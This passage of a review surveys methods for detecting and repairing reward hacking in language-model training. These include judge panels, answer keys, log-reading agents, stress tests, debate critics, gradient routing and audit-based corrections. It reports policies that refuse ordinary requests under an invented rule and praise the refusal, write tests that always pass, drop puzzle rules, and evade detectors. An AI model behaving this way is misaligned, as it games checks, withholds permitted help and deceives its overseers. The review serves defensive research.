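A panel is expensive, so the researchers also devised a measure that needs no other model, the self-internalization gap. They add the rubric to the policy's prompt and have it write ten answers to each of 300 questions. Then they calculate how probable the policy finds those answers with and without the rubric in the prompt:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

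The gap is normally negative. A gap of −0.3, for example, means that a typical token is about 1.35 times as probable with the rubric as without it. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to write, without seeing the rubric, what it would write if it could see it.

In all four main runs, the gap closely followed the panel's score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of it. The training judge's score peaked at or near the end of every run, so it never showed when to stop. Stopping at the wrong time lowered the panel's score only slightly, however. In the medical runs with the weak judge, the panel's score for the checkpoint with the highest judge score was 0.45% to 1.81% below its best, while its score for the checkpoint chosen by the gap was at most 0.13% below.

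The gap measures progress towards the rubric, so it doesn't measure anything the rubric omits. Under the strong judge, the gap improved until the end of training, so a developer who relied on it would have kept training, even though the models that compared answers without the rubric preferred the untrained policy.

### When the stronger model is misled too

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe a more serious failure. Their reference model was gpt-oss-120b, which was also the strong judge in the Scale AI study. It scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller judges on the results. Some of these judges gave a score directly. Others, the reasoning judges, learned to imitate the reference model's reasoning and wrote out their own before giving a score.

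The best judges of both kinds, direct and reasoning, agreed with the reference almost equally well on ordinary answers (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.88 and 0.89). Policies trained with the direct judges showed the usual pattern, in which the judge's score approached the maximum while the reference's score fell. With the larger reasoning judges, both scores rose. The reference's score rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, which looked like a breakthrough.

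The researchers inspected 100 outputs from a policy and found that it had learned to consistently refuse ordinary requests, invent a rule that forbade them, and praise its own refusal. The reference model treated the invented rule as real and gave these outputs high scores. The researchers rewrote the reference model's instructions several times to target the trick, without success.

The policy also did well on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares pairs of answers. In creative writing, it beat the baseline model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, in about 90% of comparisons and ranked above much stronger models. GPT-4.1 had played no part in the training, the prompts were different, and answers were compared in pairs instead of scored one at a time. Still, both misled evaluators came from OpenAI, so a panel from several companies might have done better. The same policy scored only 39%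 on the benchmark's harder prompts, and policies that started from other models did not do as well.

How a judge is trained seems to affect whether the reference model's score reveals exploitation. Liu and colleagues also trained reasoning judges that never saw the reference model's reasoning. Policies exploited those judges too, but the reference model's score revealed the exploitation. A judge that closely imitates the reference is likely to acquire its weaknesses, and a policy that exploits the judge will then get high scores from both. A developer who trains a judge on a strong model's verdicts should therefore use a different model as the reference.

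A person could have recognised this exploit from a handful of outputs, because the policy refused nearly every request. Ruling out rare exploits requires a sample of hundreds.

### Calibrating a panel on the trained policy's outputs

People can measure a panel's errors by rating some of the outputs it has graded. The sample has to include outputs that both the judge and the panel accepted, because an exploit that misleads both won't appear among their disagreements.

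Suppose the judge accepts 9,000 of 10,000 outputs, and the panel rejects 1,500 of those. People rate 100 random outputs from each group:

| Judge and panel verdicts | Outputs | Bad among 100 rated | Estimated bad outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts, panel rejects | 1,500 | 80 | 1,200 |
| Both accept | 7,500 | 6 | 450 |

The judge has wrongly accepted about 1,650 outputs. The panel's count of 1,500 is close only because it includes 300 good outputs and misses 450 bad ones, and these errors nearly cancel out. The estimate of 450 is uncertain, because 6 bad outputs in a sample of 100 are compatible with anything from about 170 to 940 in the whole group. More ratings should therefore go to the outputs that both the judge and the panel accept, even though most of them will be good.

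The calibration applies only to the checkpoint that people rated. If the policy later learned an exploit of the kind Liu and colleagues describe, a larger share of the outputs that both the judge and the panel accept would be wrong, but the panel's verdicts would not change.

### Answer keys

An answer key can be used to check whether an output is correct, however convincing it sounds. *Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) used one to track a model trained to sound like a lawyer. The reward counted citations, legal jargon and words, and did not depend on whether the answer was right. The training questions came from 16 yes-or-no legal tasks, and the researchers tested the model on 320 held-out examples. The reward climbed steadily while accuracy fell from 0.500 to 0.072.

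The reward was a simple formula, so the experiment shows what an answer key can detect but doesn't measure how often policies exploit model-based judges. The cause of the fall is also unclear. Before training, 90% of outputs contained an answer in the required form, and afterwards only 11% did. The reward favoured length, and the model learned to fill its 256-token limit before reaching the final line, where the answer belonged. It may have learned to avoid answering, or the limit may have cut the answer off. Of the roughly 35 outputs with an answer after training, 66% were right, compared with 56% before training, but the sample is too small to show an improvement.

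How developers score answers against the key also matters. During training, Sahoo and Shenk tracked a measure that gave +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none, and it stayed near zero throughout. On the 320 test examples, the same measure would have fallen from 0.10 to about 0.04 while accuracy fell by 0.43. This measure gives similar scores to a model that guesses and one that doesn't answer, so developers should report correct, wrong and missing answers separately.

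Two other checks in the experiment failed because they were too similar to the reward. The first, which the researchers had designed as a warning sign, scored how lawyerly an output looked. This score depended almost entirely on length, so it rose with the reward and then stopped distinguishing between outputs. The second tested whether citations had a plausible form. All 12 case names from one set of trained outputs passed, although only a legal database could confirm that the cases existed.

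Checking answers against a key also produces errors. Gupta and Joshi report that in mathematics, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based checkers accept are correct, but the checkers recognise only 86% to 93% of correct answers on average. On general science questions, they recognise just 35% to 58%. If training changes how the policy formats its answers, accuracy measured by a strict checker can fall even when the answers are no less correct. Reference answers can also be wrong, as are about 11% of the solutions in one popular coding benchmark. If the judge was given the same reference answer during training, its scores and the check will share the error. People can catch these problems by reading a sample of the answers that the key rejects.

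Open-ended tasks usually have no answer key. A developer can mix in questions that have one, but a policy may answer a multiple-choice medical question honestly and still pad its advice to a patient.

### Agents that read training logs

A log-reading agent looks for changes in the policy's behaviour over time. Wang, Hao and colleagues built one for CHERRL, their testbed with planted judge biases. It reads each training step's prompts, outputs, rubrics and judge scores, but isn't told which part of a score comes from the planted bonus. The agent compares early and late outputs, proposes a feature that the policy may be exploiting, and counts how often it appears. It then examines checkpoints more and more closely around the step where the feature begins to spread.

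The best version detected hacking in all six runs where it occurred. In five of them, its estimate of when hacking began was within 16 steps of the reference date. In the sixth, the estimate was 82 steps late but still within the plausible range, because the feature had spread so gradually. Simpler monitors, which examined 16 fixed checkpoints one at a time, missed hacking in three of the six runs. The agent used about five cents' worth of computing per run in the four runs with reported costs.

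All six runs in the test contained hacking, and two others were left out because the policy never exploited the planted bias, so the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm about a sound run. The agent was also less reliable at explaining the hacking than at finding when it began. In a run that rewarded a warm closing tone, it found the onset to within seven steps but described the exploit as padding with commentary on the answer. The planted biases favoured recurring phrases and formats, which are easy to count. A policy that had learned to make subtle medical errors might leave no such pattern.

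CHERRL's standard of true quality is the score from an ordinary judge without the planted bonus. To validate this standard, two authors split the scoring of outputs from 24 randomly chosen evaluation steps, using the judge's rubrics. Their scores differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is small compared with the planted bonus of 0.5, so the judge is accurate enough to show large effects. But the average doesn't show whether the judge was too generous, or whether its errors grew after hacking began. The check also couldn't test the rubrics, because the authors used the same ones as the judge.

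In another check, five authors independently labelled 120 outputs for the planted features without seeing the training step or the score. They agreed closely (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.90). People can evidently recognise an exploit consistently once someone has defined it, but noticing one that nobody has described is harder.

### Stress tests and stricter grading

Another way to look for exploitation is to change an output and see whether the judge's score changes for the right reason. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, rewrite each output in two ways. One changes only the format, for example by turning lists into paragraphs, and the other changes the content but keeps the format. They then calculate:

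format share = score lost by changing the format ÷ (score lost by changing the format + score lost by changing the content)

If removing the lists lowers the score by 0.30 and changing the content lowers it by 0.10, the format share is 0.75. The test flags an output when its format share is above 0.6.

Akter and colleagues combined this test with two other detectors and compared the results with human labels on 1,200 examples. They report a precision of 74.2% (the share of flagged examples that people also considered exploitation) and a recall of 78.6% (the share of exploitation that the method flagged). These figures match the best of the eight combinations of task and judge they list. Averaged over all eight, precision is about 72% and recall is about 76%.

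Precision also depends on how common exploits are. In these examples, about 17% of outputs were exploits. At the reported rates, the method would catch 134 of the 171 exploits in 1,000 outputs and raise 47 false alarms. If only 1% of outputs were exploits and the error rates stayed the same, it would catch about 8 and raise 56 false alarms, so only one flag in eight would be right.

The format test works only for exploits that depend on format. It caught 12% to 18% of outputs with confident falsehoods, flattering agreement or invented citations. A second detector, which tracks the correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings, caught 67% to 71% of these. That correlation fell from 0.84 to 0.61 over ten checkpoints in one setting. For these experiments, the researchers collected human preference labels at all ten checkpoints, although they say the system needs no new labels after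 an initial calibration.

Stricter grading is useful after someone has identified an exploit. Wang, Shi and colleagues had found that one policy's answers merely claimed to meet the rubric. When they told the same judge to give no credit for such claims, that policy's average score fell by roughly half, while another policy's score barely changed. The comparison is limited because the judge regraded only flagged answers, which made up 75.2% of the first policy's outputs and 1.7% of the second's. The second policy's average could not have fallen by more than 0.02, however harsh the new instructions were. Regrading some unflagged answers too would show how much of the first policy's drop comes from general strictness.

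For their final results, the researchers had a different judge, GPT-4o-mini, grade every answer. The judge had to quote the text that met each content criterion, and the researchers checked that the quotations appeared in the answer. This catches empty claims to have met a criterion, but not false statements, which are just as easy to quote. Grading every answer also mattered because, in another baseline run, the policy learned to write outlines that earned credit without the required content, and a search for self-praise could have missed them.

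### What models can take over and what people still have to do

Other models can take over most of the routine monitoring. A panel of them can grade every checkpoint to reveal when its scores diverge from the judge's, and an agent can search the logs for features that are becoming more common. An answer key can replace human ratings of whether final answers are correct, as long as people check some of the answers it rejects. Once people have described an exploit, software or a model can count how often it appears across all outputs. An alarm from any of these checks is a good reason to pause training and investigate, since a false alarm takes only a few hours of reading to rule out.

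The absence of an alarm is much weaker evidence than an alarm, and it should not be the basis for releasing a checkpoint. People still have to read a random sample of the checkpoint's outputs, including some that every model approved, and rate them without the rubric. They also have to decide whether a feature that is becoming more common is a fault. For example, an agent can report that the policy now ends most of its medical answers with a friendly offer of more help, but only someone who knows what patients need can judge whether that is padding.

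A developer can also combine a small number of human ratings with the panel's verdicts instead of the judge's. If the panel makes fewer errors than the exploited judge, this will give a more precise estimate of true quality from the same number of ratings.

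## What to do when an audit finds exploitation

When a checkpoint fails an audit, the developer has four main options. Going back to an earlier checkpoint takes the fewest resources because it requires no further training. Repairing the judge or rubric requires another training run, and changing the training method adds engineering work and often extra models. Using human labels in training usually takes the most resources, because people have to rate outputs throughout the run. Each option produces a policy that the failed audit didn't cover, so each requires a second audit.

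### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

Returning to an earlier checkpoint works if true quality rose before it fell. Whenever Kenton and colleagues trained a single policy directly against a model judge, the policy learned to exploit the judge. Accuracy on the mathematics problems rose, quickly peaked and then declined. In the Scale AI researchers' medical run with a weak judge, the HealthBench score also peaked less than halfway through.

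An earlier checkpoint can serve as the final model, but training it further against the same flawed judge would probably lead back to the same exploit. Sometimes no checkpoint is good enough. If a rubric rewards padding from the start, for example, every checkpoint may be worse than the untrained policy.

The second audit has to cover the checkpoint the developer now wants to use. An automatic search can show whether the known exploit had already begun there, and human raters then need to check a random sample for anything else.

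If the developer chose the checkpoint because it had the best human ratings, those ratings are probably too high. Suppose five checkpoints all give good answers 70% of the time, and people rate 200 answers from each. The highest-rated checkpoint will score about 74% on average, by luck alone. New ratings of the chosen checkpoint remove this bias.

### Repairing the judge or rubric

Depending on what the audit found, the developer can rewrite the rubric, tighten the judge's instructions, use a stronger model as the judge, or add a rule that rejects outputs using the exploit. The developer then has to retrain the policy, preferably from a checkpoint that doesn't use the exploit.

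A simple rule is sometimes enough to keep training from collapsing. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) describes agents that had to produce files such as spreadsheets and Word documents. An agent could save plain text with a .docx extension and still earn partial credit, because the judge looked only at the text. The researchers gave zero reward for any missing or invalid file. The training reward rose steadily with this rule but collapsed after step 40 without it. The files were valid, but the reward curve can't show whether people would have found their contents any better.

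*Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington et al., 2026) tried two repairs on medical policies, one of which was a length penalty for a policy that GPT-4o-mini had been rewarding for long answers. The average answer shrank from 3,869 to 1,815 characters, and the score on 1,000 HealthBench prompts rose from 0.296 to 0.314. However, GPT-4o-mini also graded those answers, so this evaluation had the same errors as the training judge.

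The second repair used two judges and gave an advantage of zero to the roughly 5% of outputs on which they strongly disagreed. The policy scored 0.347 on HealthBench, compared with 0.307 when the researchers averaged the two judges' scores and 0.339 for the best policy trained with one judge. GPT-4o-mini was the grader again, but it was not one of the two judges, so this result is more credible.

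### Why a repaired judge needs a new audit

Lyu and colleagues tested what happens when a repair completely removes one exploit. They repeated four training runs with the same judges and starting policies, but added a rule that rejected one pattern. The policy exploited the judge in all four runs.

In two of the four runs, researchers blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often. The policy had first exploited a different pattern, so it exploited that one again. In the other two runs, they blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited first. The policy found a different one, and the block delayed exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other.

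Exposure, which is a pattern's frequency multiplied by its false-acceptance rate, correctly predicted the exploited pattern in three of the four runs. The false-acceptance rate alone predicted none. The three-out-of-four result overstates how well exposure predicts a change, because it includes two runs in which the exploited pattern stayed the same. In the other two runs, the researchers blocked the exploit that the policy had used. In one, the policy moved to the pattern with the next-highest exposure, as predicted. In the other, the predicted pattern was text posing as a system message, but the policy exploited authoritative claims that the answer was correct, which ranked third in exposure.

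GRPO's advantage calculation helps to explain the miss. Training makes a pattern more common only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other answers to the same prompt. Roughly:

average advantage of a pattern = (its acceptance rate − overall acceptance rate) ÷ √(overall acceptance rate × overall rejection rate)

The judge accepted the fake system message 30% of the time, but it also accepted 26% of all the starting policy's outputs, so writing the message had an average advantage of only about 0.09. The judge accepted the authoritative claims 61% of the time, and their average advantage was about 0.80. Ranking patterns by frequency times average advantage, instead of frequency times false-acceptance rate, moves the winner up to second place, so this score also fails to predict the winner.

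A developer can calculate these scores for the repaired judge before retraining and block several patterns at once. But the calculation covers only patterns that someone has listed, and a repair can encourage a new one. For example, a penalty on badly formatted answers might teach the policy to copy well-formatted passages from the prompt instead of answering the question. Auditors who checked only the format would miss the copying.

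*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' guide, warns that adjusting the weights of a reward "just relocates the hack" when a policy can collect points for good behaviour without answering correctly. It recommends giving those points only for correct answers. This removes the incentive, but it requires a reliable way to recognise correct answers, and developers often use a judge because they don't have one.

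A repair may also improve one quality at the expense of another. In *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), training against a safety judge made models much less likely to comply with harmful requests. But all 15 Llama checkpoints trained this way lost to the untrained model on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness. Adding a helpfulness term to the reward reversed this for Llama but not for Qwen.

The second audit should therefore first confirm that the old exploit is gone, then have people look for new ones, again without the rubric. It should come late in the new run, because blocking one exploit may only delay the next. It should also include some outputs that the repaired judge rejects, because stricter instructions may make the judge reject good answers. Prompts unlike those in training are worth including too. Bin Tarek and Beheshti found that their penalties reduced format violations overall,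 but on health questions outside the training distribution, one of the penalised models had the lowest accuracy and the most violations of the three models compared.

### Adding a critic

A developer can change the training to give the judge more help instead of patching individual flaws. Kenton and colleagues did this with debate. One model solves a mathematics problem, and a second model criticises the solution. The judge reads both and decides whether the solution is correct, and its decision becomes the reward. After training, the developer keeps only the solver's first answer from each debate.

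With debate, the solver's accuracy rose to a higher peak than with the judge alone and then levelled off instead of falling. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the peak accuracies from training with the judge alone and training with the true answers. For example, if those peaks were 60% and 80%, debate would reach 69%.

The critic also learned to sway the judge. Its criticism identified real mistakes but used bold type, capital letters, and insistent claims that solutions contained catastrophic, irrefutable flaws. Accuracy collapsed in preliminary experiments that did not limit the length of the visible criticism. The researchers therefore imposed a limit, which they acknowledge may also prevent the critic from explaining subtle errors.

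The results are good evidence that criticism can delay or reduce exploitation on problems with definite answers. Whether it works as well for medical advice or research summaries is unknown. In the second audit, people should rate the solver's answers without seeing the criticism, since users will never see it. The developer should also have people read some debates in which the judge rejected a good answer, to find out whether the critic's objection was valid or just forceful.

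### Confining the exploit to removable parameters

Once people have described an exploit, the developer can build a detector for it. Penalising every output that the detector flags rewards exploits that it misses. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different use for the detector, called GRAFT.

GRAFT adds two sets of parameters to the model. Outputs that the detector flags update only the "forget" set, which the developer removes after training. All other outputs update both sets. The detector never changes an output's reward, so evading it earns the policy no extra reward. To make sure the remaining parameters work on their own, the researchers also train them without the forget set, on separate tasks that offer no opportunity to hack.

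In the main experiment, the model solved a number puzzle by combining given integers to reach a target, and it returned both a solution and the code to test it. It received full reward if the solution passed that test. The model could cheat by writing a test that always passed, by removing the rule that each number may appear only once, or by substituting an easier puzzle. The detector recognised only the tests that always passed.

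| Training method | Result |
|---|---|
| No intervention | Tests that always pass in most outputs |
| Penalty on flagged outputs | None of those tests, but the model removes the number rule in about 26% of outputs |
| Both parameter sets, without routing flagged outputs | Hacking in about 22% of outputs after the developer removes one set |
| GRAFT | Almost no hacking of any kind after the developer removes the forget set |

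GRAFT also raised the share of puzzles the model solved honestly by about 16 percentage points over the starting model, as much as the best alternative. The detector would find no hacking in the penalised policy, although that policy cheated in a quarter of its outputs. A second audit must therefore look for exploits that the detector can't recognise. It must also examine the policy after the forget set has been removed.

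This is promising evidence from a model with 8 billion parameters, but the task was simple and the detector raised no false alarms on it. GRAFT can fail to remove hacking, and it often lowers performance on the intended task. The developer also needs a detector that runs automatically on every training output, which is easier to build for fake tests than for subtle medical errors.

### Putting audit labels into training

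Moya and colleagues, whose impossibility results show that the training record alone can't guarantee a safe correction, propose adding labels from outside it. Their method, projected audit correction, works as follows:

1. The judge accepts or rejects each output as usual. An auditor checks each accepted output with a fixed probability, such as one in four.
2. Each wrong output that the auditor finds counts as one divided by that probability. At one in four, it counts as four errors, which makes up for the outputs that nobody checked.
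3. The algorithm estimates which change to the policy's parameters would increase accepted errors fastest.
4. It removes the part of this change that would also alter the judge's overall acceptance rate, then moves the parameters in the opposite direction.

The judge in their model never rejects a correct answer, so if accepted errors fall while the acceptance rate stays the same, correct answers rise by the same amount.

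Theorem 5.1 states how strong the correction has to be. Let g be the direction of change that raises the acceptance rate fastest and h the direction that raises accepted errors fastest. Both are gradients, so their lengths measure how fast each rate would rise. Let h′ be the part of h that is at right angles to g, and λ the strength of the correction. Accepted errors fall and correct answers increase if

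λ × |h′|² > h · g

The left side is the rate at which the correction reduces accepted errors, and the right side is the rate at which ordinary training would increase them. For example, if g = (2, 0) and h = (1, 1), then h · g = 2 and h′ = (0, 1), which has length 1, so λ must be greater than 2. At λ = 3, accepted errors fall at a rate of 1 while acceptance still rises at its normal rate of 4, so correct answers rise at a rate of 5.

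The theorem assumes that updates are exact and continuous and that audits cover every accepted error. Partial coverage can still work if reducing the audited errors also reduces the unaudited ones. Random selection helps because every accepted output has a chance of being audited.

The researchers tried the method on the digit-replacement task in which the judge checks only the last two digits. They trained the same small model, with half a billion parameters, for 20 rounds and repeated each setup five times:

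| Training | Share of accepted outputs audited | Correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO without correction | – | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Projected audit correction | 1 | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Projected audit correction | 0.5 | 93.9% | 5.2% |
| Projected audit correction | 0.25 | 95.2% | 4.4% |

Auditing a quarter of the accepted outputs worked nearly as well as auditing them all, and took an average of 72 labels per run instead of 293. The slightly lower result from auditing half is probably chance, since accuracy varied by several points between repetitions. A simpler version without step 4 finished slightly ahead at all three audit shares, at 98.4%, 97.2% and 96.1%. With full auditing, though, the projection raised accuracy faster, reaching 85.0% on a separate set of prompts after five rounds, compared with 65.6% without it.

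A program that knew the right answers supplied all the labels in this experiment. With human raters, the method would be much more expensive and less reliable. Lyu and colleagues' run had 76,800 outputs. If the judge accepted half of the outputs in a run that size, auditing a quarter of the accepted ones would take 9,600 ratings, or 320 hours at two minutes each. Auditing 1% would take only about 13 hours, but each error found would count as 100, so the estimated direction would be very noisy.

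Mistakes by the raters cause a more basic problem. If they approve a persuasive wrong answer, the judge continues to reward it even after the correction. The remaining errors will tend to be ones that these raters miss, so the second audit should use different people, ideally with more expertise or more time per answer. It should also check for good answers that the judge rejects, because the guarantee doesn't cover them.

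### How an audit loses its independence

Human ratings are a useful test partly because the policy hasn't been trained to satisfy them. Once the ratings affect the reward, the raters become part of the judge, and the policy can learn to exploit them too. The same is true of a reference panel.

Experiments with automatic detectors show how this can happen. Jiang and colleagues trained a policy to write code, with a penalty for outputs that a detector scored as likely cheating. One detector relied on word frequencies. Before training, it gave a random case of cheating a higher score than a random honest solution 96% of the time. After training, it did so only 14% of the time, so cheating usually scored lower than honest work. A detector not used in the reward still flagged 96% of the cheating.

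Penalizing detected cheating doesn't always lead to evasion. In the same study, a penalty based on the model's internal states reduced cheating from 95.9% to 4.0% of the solutions that passed the visible tests, and the detector remained accurate. But a detector can stop working even if the behaviour stays rare. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) compared two ways of using detectors in training. Subtracting the detector's score from the reward kept hacking near zero in all three repetitions. Building the detector directly into the training objective worked less well. By step 720, none of the detectors used that way flagged known examples of hacking at their original thresholds, even in runs where the policy rarely hacked.

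An audit can also lose its independence if developers use its results to choose checkpoints, even if those results never affect the reward. Suppose a bad checkpoint has a 5% chance of passing. If the developer audits up to ten bad checkpoints and releases the first that passes, the chance of releasing one is about 40%, assuming separate samples. Reusing the same raters makes the problem worse, because repeated selection favours checkpoints whose errors those raters don't notice.

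### Keeping the final audit separate

Developers need frequent human feedback to find exploits and repair the judge, so the practical solution is to keep two groups of raters and two sets of prompts. The first group works throughout development, and developers can use its ratings to help revise the rubric, choose a checkpoint or calculate the reward. The second group rates only the checkpoint that developers propose to release, and developers write the rule for passing beforehand.

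The developer should split the prompts before training starts and keep close variants of a question in the same set, so that the policy isn't trained on one version and tested on another in the final audit. The final raters shouldn't have supplied preference labels for the reward model or seen the development ratings. They still need training, with examples from other models or retired prompts. Mixing in some outputs from the failed checkpoint would show whether these raters can recognise the old exploit.

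A second group of raters with the same background and time limit may miss the same errors as the first, so a final audit in which raters with more expertise check fewer outputs may be a better use of the same budget. Similarly, *MEMENTO* (2026) used a different judge model for evaluation than for training, to keep any exploitation of the training judge from inflating the reported accuracy. But both judges were Qwen models, so they may have shared some errors.

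If the checkpoint fails the final audit, the developer can read the bad outputs to guide repairs. The audit prompts then become part of the development set, so the next candidate needs new prompts and preferably new raters. Developers should budget for at least two final audits, because those who plan only one will be tempted to reuse it.
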